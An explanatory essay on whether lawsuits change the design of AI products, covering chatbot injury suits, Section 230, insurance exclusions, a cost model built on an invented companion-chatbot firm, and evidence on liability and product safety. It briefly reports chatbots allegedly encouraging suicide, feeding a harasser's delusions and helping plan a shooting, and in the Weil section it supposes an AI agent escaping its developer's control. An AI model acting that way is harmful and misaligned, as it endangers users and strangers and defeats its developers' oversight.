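# Does litigation change the design of AI products?

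## What a lawsuit can require, and what counts as a design change

In a product lawsuit, someone asks a court to hold a company responsible for harm caused by something it sells. In the United States, the company may have to pay money, make binding written promises, or obey a judge's order. Makers of cigarettes, opioids and cars faced these suits before the technology industry did. Now families blame suicides and violence on ChatGPT and on Character.AI, a service where users talk with invented characters. State governments accuse Instagram and Facebook of keeping children online for too long.

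A company that loses a lawsuit over harm caused by its product may redesign the product, or it may keep selling it unchanged and cover the payment from profits, higher prices or insurance. A *design change* is a change in what a product does or how the company offers it. Payments, new warnings and new advertising do not count, though one settlement can include all of them along with design changes.

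### Who sues

Injured people or their families bring most injury suits, relying on tort law, the rules on when one party must compensate another for a wrong. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from a University of Minnesota law journal, lists strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death among the theories that plaintiffs now use against chatbot makers. In a negligence claim, the jury decides whether the company took reasonable care, while in a strict liability claim it examines the product, so even a careful company can lose.

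Gabison and Xian (2025) explain in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that American law recognises three kinds of product defect: flawed design, manufacturing mistakes and inadequate warnings. They add that courts in design cases may compare the product with alternative designs, which brings the inquiry close to negligence again. A design-defect trial is therefore partly an argument about how else the company could have built the product. A warning claim gives the company much less reason to redesign it, because a new label may be enough.

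Whether a chatbot is a product remains in dispute, since software resembles both goods and services. The classification matters because service providers are usually liable only for negligence. A mother brought *Garcia v. Character Technologies* after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In an early ruling on the question, Judge Anne Conway held in May 2025 that Character.AI is a product where the claims concern defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

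Consumers often sue as a class when they have lost money rather than suffered harm to their health. A few named people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. If a judge approves a settlement, it typically binds every class member who does not opt out.

State attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, sue on the public's behalf, often under consumer-protection statutes. They can seek court orders and civil penalties, which are fines paid to the government, often counted per violation. The California Attorney General's office describes one such suit in *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order* (2026). Attorneys general filed it in 2023 over features of Instagram and Facebook that they say drive excessive use by children. School districts and local governments also bring claims. The main federal plaintiff is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices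 unfair and deceptive business practices. It can sue in court, or it can try a case before an in-house judge and issue the order itself.

### Mass torts and bellwether trials

A mass tort is a large group of injury claims against the same defendants over the same product. Federal mass torts often go to a single judge for everything that happens before trial, an arrangement called multidistrict litigation. The suits over social media and young users are a current example. In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), Judge Jacqueline Nguyen of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, describes thousands of suits before one trial judge, who sorted them into five tracks. Two tracks consist mostly of individual injury claims, one holds claims by attorneys general, one holds claims by school districts and local governments, and one holds claims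 against Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, personally. *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the number of federal suits at about 2,400.

No court can try that many cases one by one, so the judge and the lawyers choose a few for early trial. These bellwether trials show what the remaining claims may be worth. Each verdict binds only the parties to that case, but it affects the other cases through settlement talks. A string of losses raises the company's cost of settling the rest, and a string of wins lowers it.

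Stanford's Rhode Center cautions in *Bellwether Trials* that drawing inferences from a handful of cases raises due-process concerns, since the other claimants get no individual consideration. Bellwethers can also be a poor guide to product design, because they show the company what the claims might cost but may give little detail about which feature the jury held against it.

### How a case ends

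A judge dismisses a suit when the claim would fail in law even if every alleged fact were true, and the company then owes nothing. If the suit goes to trial and the jury finds for the plaintiff, the jury awards money. Juries do not order redesigns, but a judge may order one afterwards if the plaintiffs asked for it and the law allows it.

Most disputes that survive dismissal never get that far, because the parties settle. A private settlement is a contract, and the parties often keep its terms secret. It may include *conduct terms*, clauses that require the company to do or stop doing something other than pay. If the company breaks one, the other side generally has to bring a new claim for breach of contract. Private settlements also leave the law unchanged. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank,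 lists among the open disputes whether chatbots are products and whether the First Amendment protects what they produce.

A *consent decree*, or consent judgment, also starts as a settlement, but the court enters it as its own order. The judge can then enforce the terms by holding the company in contempt, which can mean fines that grow until it complies. Many decrees require an independent auditor to check compliance, and many expire on a fixed date.

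An *injunction* is a court order to do or stop doing something. The judge imposes the terms, and a company that disobeys them faces penalties for contempt. A judge can also issue an injunction before trial, when the plaintiff shows that waiting would do lasting damage.

Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) describes a very narrow court order. A woman told a San Francisco court that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that the chatbot had fed his delusions about her. Days after she sued, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a further hearing on May 6. Compliance was easy to check, because an account is either locked or not. The order changed nothing for other users, so a court can use its strongest power, a direct order, against an AI company without changing the product's design.

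### Three limits on what a court can do

Rule 65(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a federal injunction to state its terms specifically and describe the required or forbidden acts in reasonable detail, without referring the reader to another document. The rule is this strict because courts can punish violations as contempt, and they should not punish anyone for disobeying an order whose meaning they had to guess.

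The Fifth Circuit's decision in *Myers v. Stephen F. Austin State University* (2025) shows how strictly judges can read the rule. A Texas university had cut several women's teams, and a trial judge ordered it to "preserve" them while the athletes' discrimination suit went on. The appeals court threw out the order, asking whether the university had to hire a new bowling coach, and by when, and whether it had to enter as many competitions as the year before. The judges noted that orders that survive usually give benchmarks and deadlines. The opinion carries little weight as precedent because it is unpublished, but it applies a principle the Supreme Court laid down in 1974.

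The same problem defeated an FTC order in a case closer to technology. LabMD, a medical laboratory, had exposed patient data, and the FTC told it to set up a security program "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. WilmerHale's *Eleventh Circuit Concludes FTC Data Security Order Unenforceable* (2018) explains that the appeals court refused to enforce the order because it named no specific act to stop and held the company to a standard of reasonableness too indefinite to enforce. An order to make a chatbot "reasonably safe for teenagers" would probably fail for the same reason, but an order to end every minor's session after an hour would not fail on this ground. The rule therefore encourages judges to order changes to features that can be counted or timed, whether or not those features caused the harm.

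Rule 65(d) also limits an order's reach to the parties, their officers, employees, agents and lawyers, and others who act in concert with them, if they have notice of the order (*Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*). An order against one company therefore does not require a competitor with an identical product to change its design.

The next limit is the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars government, including courts, from restricting speech except in narrow categories. It matters here because chatbots mostly produce words. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports that developers say curbs on chatbot activity would violate the amendment. The AEI commentary, which takes the same view, argues that First Amendment protection would defeat most tort claims unless the plaintiff could meet the very demanding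 test for incitement to violence.

In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) in *Garcia*, the free-speech advocacy group FIRE argues that if AI output has no free-speech protection, plaintiffs who dislike certain ideas could use the courts to make developers remove them. This argument is strongest against orders about what a chatbot may say on a subject, and much weaker against a limit on session length.

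Judge Conway left open whether Character.AI's output is speech, writing only that she was "not prepared to hold" that it is at that early stage. Parties in other cases are still disputing the question. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* covers a federal case in which the widow of a man killed in a mass shooting at Florida State University says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Age checks also raise a speech question, since they can deter adults from viewing lawful material. The Supreme Court has upheld a Texas law that requires them on sexually explicit websites, as Crowell & Moring's *Section 230 Reform* notes, but a general-purpose chatbot is a different sort of service.

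Section 230, part of a 1996 federal statute, protects online services from liability for what other people post. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) lists three conditions for barring a claim: the defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service, the claim treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker, and the information came from somebody else. Exceptions include federal criminal law and intellectual property law. The protection also doesn't apply if the company helped create what made the content unlawful. Plaintiffs who sue over a service's design have had mixed results.

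In the social media litigation, the trial judge let many design claims proceed but barred others because the features were closely tied to publishing users' posts. Meta tried to appeal immediately, but the Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeal in August 2026, holding that Section 230 is a defence to liability and gives no immunity from being sued. A company with a good Section 230 argument may therefore still have to hand over internal documents and go through a trial before an appeals court will hear that argument.

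Chatbots may not meet the third condition, because they compose their own sentences. Another paper from the Congressional Research Service treats whether the statute covers generative AI as an open question, and according to Crowell & Moring, Justice Neil Gorsuch has said publicly that it does not. When a radio host sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had made up a link between him and embezzlement, the company won under ordinary defamation law and did not invoke Section 230. *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, suggests that AI companies have reason to avoid raising Section 230, because a court that considered the statute's reach might rule that AI output is not speech at all, and the company would then lose both defences. Congress may settle part of this. A California Assembly analysis from mid-2026 describes a bipartisan federal proposal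 to end Section 230 over two years.

### Where an AI product can change

A chatbot is a trained model inside an app, with several layers of control between the two. A company responding to a lawsuit, whether by choice or because it has to, can change any of these parts.

| Place | What it is | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The text, images and other material from which the model learns | Leaving out a category of violent material |
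| Model weights | The numbers inside the model that training sets and that shape its answers | Further training so that the model stops encouraging self-harm |
| System instructions | Standing text that the company gives the model before the user types anything | Telling the model to drop its character when a user mentions suicide |
| Guardrails | Filters, instructions or training steps meant to stop certain outputs | A second program that reads each reply and blocks some |
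| Product features | The app around the model, including memory of past chats, session length and notifications | Ending a session after an hour |
| Age assurance | Any method of estimating or verifying a user's age | Asking for an identity document |
| Availability | Who can use the product, and where | Closing open-ended chat to minors |
| Marketing | How the company describes and promotes the product | No longer calling the chatbot a friend |

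A change in marketing does not count as a design change, because the program itself stays the same. The table includes marketing because companies often change it first.

The other places differ in cost and in how much an outsider can see. Replacing training data properly means training the model again, which is slow and expensive. Changing a model after its initial training is often quicker. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in the *International AI Safety Report* that improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques used at this stage, and developers can use some of the same techniques to correct a model's behaviour. System instructions are even quicker to change. An employee can rewrite them in an afternoon and restore the old version the next day, and users may never know about either change.

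Changes to a model's behaviour are also hard to verify, whereas a session limit can be checked with a clock. Gabison and Xian list instability among the weaknesses of language models, which can respond differently to the same question, or a paraphrase of it, on different tries. An auditor who asks a forbidden question once and is refused therefore learns very little. A court would need an agreed set of questions, a number of attempts and a failure rate that counts as a breach to enforce an order about output.

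### Cause, experience and duration

A lawsuit has changed a product's design only if the suit caused the change, the change altered what users experience, and the change lasted. Each condition requires different evidence.

It is easiest to show that a lawsuit caused a design change when an order or settlement names the change. It is much harder when a company announces new protections a few months after someone sues, because a new statute, bad press or a rival's product may have led to the same decision. The effect on users depends on how many people encounter the change and how it alters their use of the product. To find out whether the change lasts, researchers need to check the product after the decree has expired and the audits have ended. This is harder with AI because companies replace their models often, and a promise about one model may lapse when that model is replaced.

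Suppose a company called Perch runs an app in which a chatbot plays the user's friend. The parents of a 15-year-old sue, and Perch settles. It agrees that for two years it will show users under 18 a notice suggesting a break after three hours of unbroken chat. Nobody at Perch had planned such a notice, and the settlement describes it word for word, so the suit caused it. But Perch's teenage users seldom chat for more than 40 minutes at a stretch, and half of them gave a false birth date when they signed up, so almost nobody sees the notice. Perch removes it the day the two years end.

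During the same lawsuit, Perch cuts the chatbot's memory from a year of conversation to a week to save on computing. Users complain that the chatbot has forgotten them, but the shorter memory is still in place five years later. The lawsuit did not cause this change, although Perch's lawyers described it to the judge as a safety measure.

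## When a payment changes a design and when it is absorbed

Perch, the invented chatbot company, agreed to show a notice that almost nobody saw. It could instead have agreed only to pay money. If a company pays every family that sues and doesn't change its app, the payments become a running expense. Whether paying is cheaper than a safer design depends on a few quantities the company can estimate in advance.

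### The redesign condition

Suppose Perch considers a change that would prevent some of the serious injuries for which families blame its chatbot.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| c | Yearly cost of the redesign: engineering, computing, and the revenue lost when people use the safer app less | $50 million |
| n | Harms that the redesign would prevent each year | 15 |
| h | Loss to the victim from each harm | $5 million |
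| p | Chance that a harm leads to a payment | 1 in 5 |
| d | What the company pays for each harm that leads to a payment | $5 million |

The redesign would spare Perch expected payments of p × n × d a year. A company that cares only about money will therefore redesign when

p × n × d > c

Here the left side is $15 million. Perch would spend $50 million on the redesign to save $15 million, so it leaves the design unchanged. Yet preventing the 15 harms is worth n × h, or $75 million a year, to the people who would have suffered them, so society would be $25 million better off with the redesign, after subtracting its cost.

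The gap comes entirely from p, because every family that recovers gets full compensation but 12 of the 15 harms cost Perch nothing. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2024) uses AI legal advice to explain why p may be low for AI products. Providers write liability waivers into their terms of service, opaque models make cause and fault hard to prove, and the expert evidence can cost more than the claim is worth.

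Most courts judge a design by comparing it with a safer alternative and weighing the risk it adds against the usefulness it adds (Hylton, 2013, *The Law and Economics of Products Liability*). That test includes all 15 harms, while Perch's calculation includes only the three it expects to pay for. A jury could therefore reasonably find the design defective even though Perch would save money by keeping it.

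### Money owed for the past

Suppose Perch loses a trial and owes a sum S for injuries that have already happened. Let N be the number of harms it expects next year under the old design. If it keeps that design, it will pay S + p × N × d. If it redesigns, it will pay S + c + p × (N − n) × d. S cancels because it appears in both totals, so the condition for redesigning is the same as before. This holds whether S is $2 million or $2 billion, as long as the company can pay. A sum large enough to use up its cash may prevent a redesign that it would otherwise have funded.

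Pending claims also belong in S, even if there are thousands of them, because a redesign cannot undo injuries that the plaintiffs have already suffered. Only the liability that future users will create counts in the decision to redesign.

A verdict therefore changes the decision only if it changes what the company expects to pay for later harms. In the example, Perch would redesign if the loss convinced its lawyers that p was now above two in three, or that future payments would average more than about $16.7 million. A loss in a bellwether trial can do this. Keeping the old design after a loss can also raise d, because a later jury may punish a company that knew of the danger.

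### Multiplying the award

Punitive damages are sums that a jury awards on top of compensation, to punish and deter. In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue that the total award should equal the harm divided by the probability that the wrongdoer is held liable. If one harm in five leads to payment, each total award should be five times the harm, so that it also covers the four harms for which the company paid nothing.

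Perch would reverse its choice if the awards against it were five times as large. Civil penalties counted per user can have the same effect, even when few families sue. Suppose a state has a one-in-five chance of winning $100 a year for each of Perch's 4 million users under 18 while the feature stays in place. The expected penalty is $80 million a year, and the redesign would end it.

| What Perch expects to pay | Yearly saving from the redesign | Choice at a cost of $50 million |
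|---|---|---|
| $5 million for each harm that leads to payment | $15 million | Keep the design |
| The same, doubled by punitive damages | $30 million | Keep the design |
| The same, multiplied by five | $75 million | Redesign |
| $5 million per paid harm, plus the state's penalty | $95 million | Redesign |

A per-user penalty gives a company a reason to change its design only if the penalty keeps accruing. If a state collects once, for users in earlier years, the payment only adds to S.

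The second row matters because American courts limit punitive damages. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996) the Supreme Court struck down an award as unconstitutional and set guideposts without fixing a cap. It has since indicated that punitive awards should rarely reach ten times the compensation. In *Exxon Shipping v. Baker* the Court limited punitive damages in maritime cases to the amount of the compensation. *Punitive Damages by Numbers* criticizes the Court for basing that limit on the median ratio in samples of past verdicts, which it argues is not a sound basis for an upper bound. Perch's fivefold award needs punitive damages of four times the compensation, which the general guideline permits but the maritime limit would forbid. If only one harm in 20 led to payment, punitive damages would have to be 19 times the compensation.

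Jurors also have to guess p, the probability that a company is punished, with little information. That probability usually falls when a company behaves better, so the incentive depends on whether the court calculates the multiplier for each defendant or uses an average.

### Insurance and the new exclusions

Insurance weakens the condition because the insurer makes the payment. If a policy covers 80% of every claim and the premium never changes, the redesign saves Perch $3 million a year and its insurer $12 million. The insurer can restore the incentive by charging more to customers with worse records. Amir and colleagues propose this for AI legal services, with premiums and deductibles that depend on measured performance. Insurers need loss data to set such prices, and the economics site EconoFact reports that they have no reliable data on AI incidents.

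Some insurers have responded by excluding AI losses. Ordinary business policies used to cover these losses because nothing in them said otherwise. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this "silent AI" with the hacking losses that insurers found themselves covering 20 years ago, before they wrote cyber exclusions. Insurers particularly fear many identical claims arriving together. In Lyons's example, one badly calibrated inspection system passes a whole run of faulty goods before anyone notices.

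In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the forms on which most US general liability insurers build their policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three:

- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.
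- CG 40 48 removes only the personal and advertising injury cover.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from the separate cover for products and completed work.

Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer Jergler interviewed, had seen more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use these forms, but expected their real uptake to become clear only as policies came up for renewal. By November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described exclusions spreading through both general and professional liability policies.

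Brokers have objected to broad AI exclusions. John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). He also said that claims had so far been very limited. Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's risk business, said that where AI merely adds to an existing risk, nobody will be able to separate its part in a loss from other causes.

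An insurance exclusion leaves the policyholder to pay, which gives it more reason to prevent the harm. However, the standard exclusion forms apply to many businesses that only use AI. A clinic or a retailer can't retrain a chatbot. It can stop using the product or press the developer for a contract that covers its losses, so some of the pressure may reach the developer, but only through the market.

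Developers have a different problem, which is finding enough insurance. Insurance Journal (2025) relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks. One source put the figure much lower, and everyone the newspaper consulted agreed that the cover fell far short of the possible losses. According to PYMNTS, a payments news service, OpenAI discussed setting up a "captive", an insurer owned by the company it insures, and an executive at the broker Aon said the market lacked the capacity to insure model developers. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* estimated that OpenAI could draw on about $60 billion to cover such losses. Anthropic was already using its own funds towards a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

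Self-insurance restores a company's full financial incentive to redesign its product, because the company keeps every dollar it avoids paying in claims. It does not change the cost of the redesign, and OpenAI's pool of investor money is large enough that the company could pay many ordinary verdicts without changing the product.

Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing describes risks on both sides of the comparison. The company warned that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI-related incidents (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). It has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without an upper limit (Sellers, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, 2026). Both facts raise the amount Anthropic might have to pay itself.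 But the company also warned that extra safety testing could hurt its competitive position, and that loss belongs in c (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

### Limited assets, prices, tax and delay

Amir and colleagues draw on the economist Steven Shavell to explain that a company ignores any liability beyond its assets, because it cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a start-up worth $100 million runs a 1% yearly risk of causing $1 billion in harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the start-up can lose only its $100 million, so its expected loss is $1 million. It will refuse a $5 million fix that would remove the risk. Small AI companies are the most likely to be in this position, because a few employees can serve thousands of users. When insurance excludes a harm that such a company causes, victims have nobody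 to collect from, and the company gains little incentive to prevent the harm, since its own losses stop at bankruptcy.

Polinsky and Shavell, in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, accept that firms raise prices to cover legal costs, and Hylton describes the result as a hidden liability premium in the price of the product. Higher prices shift the cost to customers but leave the redesign condition mostly intact. If Perch can charge $2 more a month because every rival faces the same suits, it can still charge that after a redesign and keep the $15 million. But the redesign becomes less urgent, because Perch's profits no longer suffer while it waits. A lawsuit against Perch alone would hurt more, since it could not raise its price without losing users to rivals.

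American companies can generally deduct damages and settlements from taxable income, and they can usually deduct the cost of a redesign too, so tax has little effect on which is cheaper. Penalties paid to a government are generally not deductible, so at the 21% federal rate, a dollar of penalty costs a company as much after tax as $1.27 of spending on engineers.

Litigation also has costs beyond the award. Polinsky and Shavell report that for every dollar an injured customer receives, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses. If Perch spent 50 cents on lawyers for each dollar it paid out, its saving from the redesign would rise from $15 million to $22.5 million, still too little to justify the change. Damage to Perch's reputation could make up the difference. Before trial each side must hand over relevant documents, a process called discovery, and internal warnings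 may become public when the case reaches court. If the publicity would cost Perch more than $27.5 million a year in lost sales, and the redesign would prevent that loss, the company should redesign.

Reputation works only if customers learn of the danger and care about it. Hylton notes that product liability mostly concerns goods with obvious benefits and hidden risks. A companion chatbot fits that description because a parent can see that a teenager enjoys it but cannot read every conversation.

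Delay favours the company. At an interest rate of 10%, a $15 million payment due in five years costs about $9.3 million today, while the company has to pay for a redesign immediately. Courts sometimes add interest to awards, which offsets part of this advantage. An AI developer may also have replaced the model at issue before the verdict, and can then argue that the new one has a different p.

### How jurors divide fault with an AI system

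The example assumed that Perch pays either the whole loss or nothing. But juries often divide fault among several parties, and in many states a defendant owes only its own share. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how people divide fault when generative AI is involved. An AI system cannot be a defendant, so jurors have to assign any blame they would place on it to a person or a company.

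In the experiment, 199 Americans recruited online acted as jurors, and each read two of four stories. In one, a scammer cloned a voice to fake a kidnapping. In another, a man with a history of kidney problems followed an AI-generated weight-loss plan a friend had given him. The other two concerned a leaked manuscript and deleted business data.

First the participants divided fault, in percentages, among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI system itself. Then the researchers told them that the AI could not legally bear fault, and they divided the fault again among the other three. Finally the participants learned how the law turns percentages into money, and a live calculator showed the effect of their percentages.

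Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both stories, 69 (36%) put some fault on the AI in at least one. In 71 of 97 judgments (73%), some of that fault went to the victim or the user, which fails the standard that the company should take over all the blame placed on its AI. A looser standard lets the AI's share spread in proportion to the fault each party already had. The victim or the user received more than a proportional share in 26 of 95 judgments (27%).

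One participant first assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. With the AI removed, the participant assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. The company's share fell even though the AI was its own system. If each defendant owes only its share of a $5 million loss, the company would pay $1.5 million. It would have paid $2.75 million if the AI's 15% had been added to its original 40%.

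This shrinks d, which makes redesign less likely. Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability as a remedy when companies and users deploy or use generative AI carelessly. Under that rule, the victim can collect everything the defendants owe from any one of them, usually the company. In the example, the company could have to pay $3.75 million. The rule doesn't help where the blame moved only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 judgments.

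Jurors might invent a little fault for a rich company to trigger such a rule. The last phase of the experiment tested this with several rules under which a small change in fault percentages makes a large difference in money. Participants crossed the critical threshold in 10 of 258 judgments after learning of such a rule, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. Pooling the data, the researchers estimated a shift of 3.9 percentage points towards outcomes that favour the victim.

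The experiment is only a rough guide to trials, because participants decided alone, from short written stories, without hearing lawyers. In two of the stories, the company also played no part in causing the harm, so shifting blame to the user was often reasonable.

### Weil's case for very large awards

The fivefold award makes up for harms that go uncompensated because victims do not sue or cannot win. However, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes, up to human extinction, after which compensation would not be feasible. Even short of extinction, a developer whose AI system killed a million people would go bankrupt and, as Weil writes in *Your AI Breaks It?*, would have no financial reason to care whether the death toll rose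 further.

Weil would charge developers for these risks earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases. Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's control and does $10 million of damage before engineers stop it, and the same conduct carried a one-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected cost of that disaster is $100 million, so the jury would award $110 million in total. A developer that expects such awards has reason to pay for precautions against both the accident and the disaster.

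The proposal also includes strict liability and compulsory insurance. The law already applies strict liability to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of the argument, Weil names the need to prove negligence and the limits on punitive damages as the two main failings of current law. According to Nguyen and colleagues, no American jurisdiction has enacted strict liability for AI products, while the European Union applies it to those released from December 9, 2026. The compulsory insurance would grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College's (2026) notice of a talk by Weil.

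Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law as a "gap-filler" until governments regulate advanced AI properly. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability deals directly with the central problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people.

Polinsky and Shavell partly support Weil on this point. They think product liability adds little for widely sold products, because customers and regulators already punish unsafe ones. But they make an exception for harm to strangers, such as fishermen after an oil spill, who are not customers and so cannot stop buying the product. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would be strangers in this sense.

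A harder objection is that developers might learn to prevent the small, visible accidents that lead to lawsuits while leaving the larger danger in place. Weil accepts this possibility in the discussion under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. The answer offered there is to make punitive damages depend heavily on how closely the small harm and the large risk are correlated, so that developers gain most from precautions that reduce both. Somebody would have to estimate that correlation, and juries already struggle with the simpler question of how often a company escapes liability. The awards would also run into the Supreme Court's limits on punitive damages, since even the $110 million award in the example includes punitive damages ten times the compensation.

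Compulsory insurance faces the shortage of capacity that Anthropic and Aon describe. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) suggests that the leading AI companies insure one another through a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. With their own money at stake, the members would enforce safety standards, review one another's incidents and pay jointly for safety research.

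## What verdicts have done to product safety

Under the redesign condition, a company changes its product when it expects the change to save more in payments than it costs. If American courts often give companies this reason to redesign, products should have become safer when lawsuits became more common. Economists have looked for this effect since the 1980s, mainly in industries where claims rose steeply within a few years.

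### Accident rates when lawsuits multiplied

Polinsky and Shavell reviewed the research in 2010 and found studies of three industries. One was small aircraft, whose makers spent $24 million defending and paying injury claims in 1976 and $210 million in 1986. Robert Martin found that fatal accidents fell more slowly in 1970–1989, when the manufacturers faced strict liability, than in 1950–1969. Randy Nelson and James Drews later argued that strict liability had made flying more dangerous by depressing sales of new planes, so that pilots kept flying old ones.

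Lawsuits over the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from about two a year in 1978–1980 to 217 a year in 1985–1987. Richard Manning found that the vaccine stayed essentially the same throughout. This is a weak test of whether lawsuits can change a product's design, because biology and federal approval leave vaccine makers few other designs.

For cars, John Graham looked for a link between liability and road deaths from 1950 to 1988 and could not detect one. He also studied five safety problems in detail, including the fuel tank of the Ford Pinto and the roll bar of the Jeep CJ. He judged that regulators and worried customers would eventually have brought about each improvement without lawsuits, but that liability had contributed to most of them and sometimes made them happen sooner.

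Polinsky and Shavell concluded that liability had at most a small effect on the safety of planes, cars and vaccines. They based their doubts about lawsuits over widely sold products partly on this evidence, but accepted that market forces and regulation may be unusually strong in these industries.

The effect of lawsuits on product safety is hard to see in accident totals. Suppose defective products cause 5% of all accidents, and lawsuits prevent a fifth of those. Total accidents then fall by 1%, which a researcher could easily mistake for ordinary variation between years, even though the lawsuits could have spared thousands of people.

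### Lawsuits, regulators and customers acting together

In *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) objected that the three industry studies measured what happened when courts added strict liability to the older law of negligence, warranty and fraud, which was not what Polinsky and Shavell were questioning. Nobody had measured how safe products would be if injured customers could not sue at all. Goldberg and Zipursky also thought it unfair to count a thin research literature as evidence against lawsuits.

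Critics of Polinsky and Shavell pointed to a 1983 study by George Eads and Peter Reuter, who interviewed executives at large companies. The executives said that product liability influenced their design decisions more than regulation or reputation did, although the lawsuits often gave no clear direction. Polinsky and Shavell had left out such interviews because interviews do not measure accidents. In *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified* (2010), they stood by their original view.

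The Ford Pinto shows why this dispute is hard to settle. After reports of fuel tank fires, the federal car safety regulator opened an investigation and tightened its fuel tank standard, and Ford changed the tanks, including in older cars that the new standard did not cover. Injured people were suing Ford in the same years. Each kind of pressure can lead to the others, since a lawsuit may uncover documents that become news, the news may prompt an investigation, and the investigation may bring in more plaintiffs.

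Lawsuits can change products through publicity and regulation, so a researcher who holds those constant will miss part of the lawsuits' effect. But ignoring them means crediting the lawsuits with changes that would have happened anyway. Many private settlements are also secret, which makes the effect harder to measure.

One part of the question, whether a verdict drives away customers and investors, is easier to isolate. Garber and Adams (1998), in *Product and Stock Market Responses to Automotive Product Liability Verdicts*, collected verdicts on cars and light trucks from 1985 to 1996. For 61 verdicts against manufacturers, they compared the model's sales in the following month with a forecast. Sales were about 2% below the forecast on average, or about 1% with a different forecasting method. The results varied so much between verdicts that a shortfall this small could easily be due to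 chance.

Garber and Adams measured changes in share prices over the two trading days after a verdict, adjusting for overall market movements. On average, prices rose by 0.1% after 64 verdicts against American carmakers and fell by 0.2% after 116 verdicts in their favour. These changes are the opposite of what one would expect, and too small to be meaningful. However, share prices fell substantially after three of the four awards above $50 million.

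Car buyers may not hear about most trials. *Newspaper Coverage of Automotive Product Liability Verdicts* (1999) reports that several dozen newspapers ran almost no articles on 259 verdicts that carmakers won. Manufacturers may also settle the cases that would alarm buyers most.

Viscusi and Hersch (1990), in *The Market Response to Product Safety Litigation*, found that lawsuits hurt share prices, but they studied 29 suits that the *Wall Street Journal* had covered. Only five of the 64 verdicts against carmakers in Garber and Adams's share-price sample appeared in that newspaper within two trading days. Investors seem to react to the rare case that threatens a company's finances. An ordinary verdict gives a company little reason to fear for its sales.

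### Fear of a suit and the suit itself

Lawsuits can also affect safety by changing how much companies invest in new products. In *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, Viscusi summarises two studies he did with Michael Moore. Companies with low or moderate liability costs spent more on research as those costs rose, but when costs were already very high, further increases led companies to spend less. Innovative industries also pay more in liability relative to their sales, and Viscusi concludes from this that courts treat new technology harshly. But new products may be more dangerous at first, which would produce the same pattern.

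Viscusi also cites Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd, who estimated that state laws limiting liability prevented 24,000 accidental deaths between 1981 and 2000. They argue that lower liability costs make safety-enhancing goods and services cheaper, so people use them more. This is evidence about prices and access more than about design, and many of the deaths they counted were not caused by product defects.

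The most detailed study of actual lawsuits, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024), covers 45 leading medical device manufacturers from 1995 to 2020. It matches the number of applications each company made to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell new devices with federal mass litigation over injuries. Sixteen of the companies faced such litigation, which included about 215,000 individual cases and lasted seven years on average.

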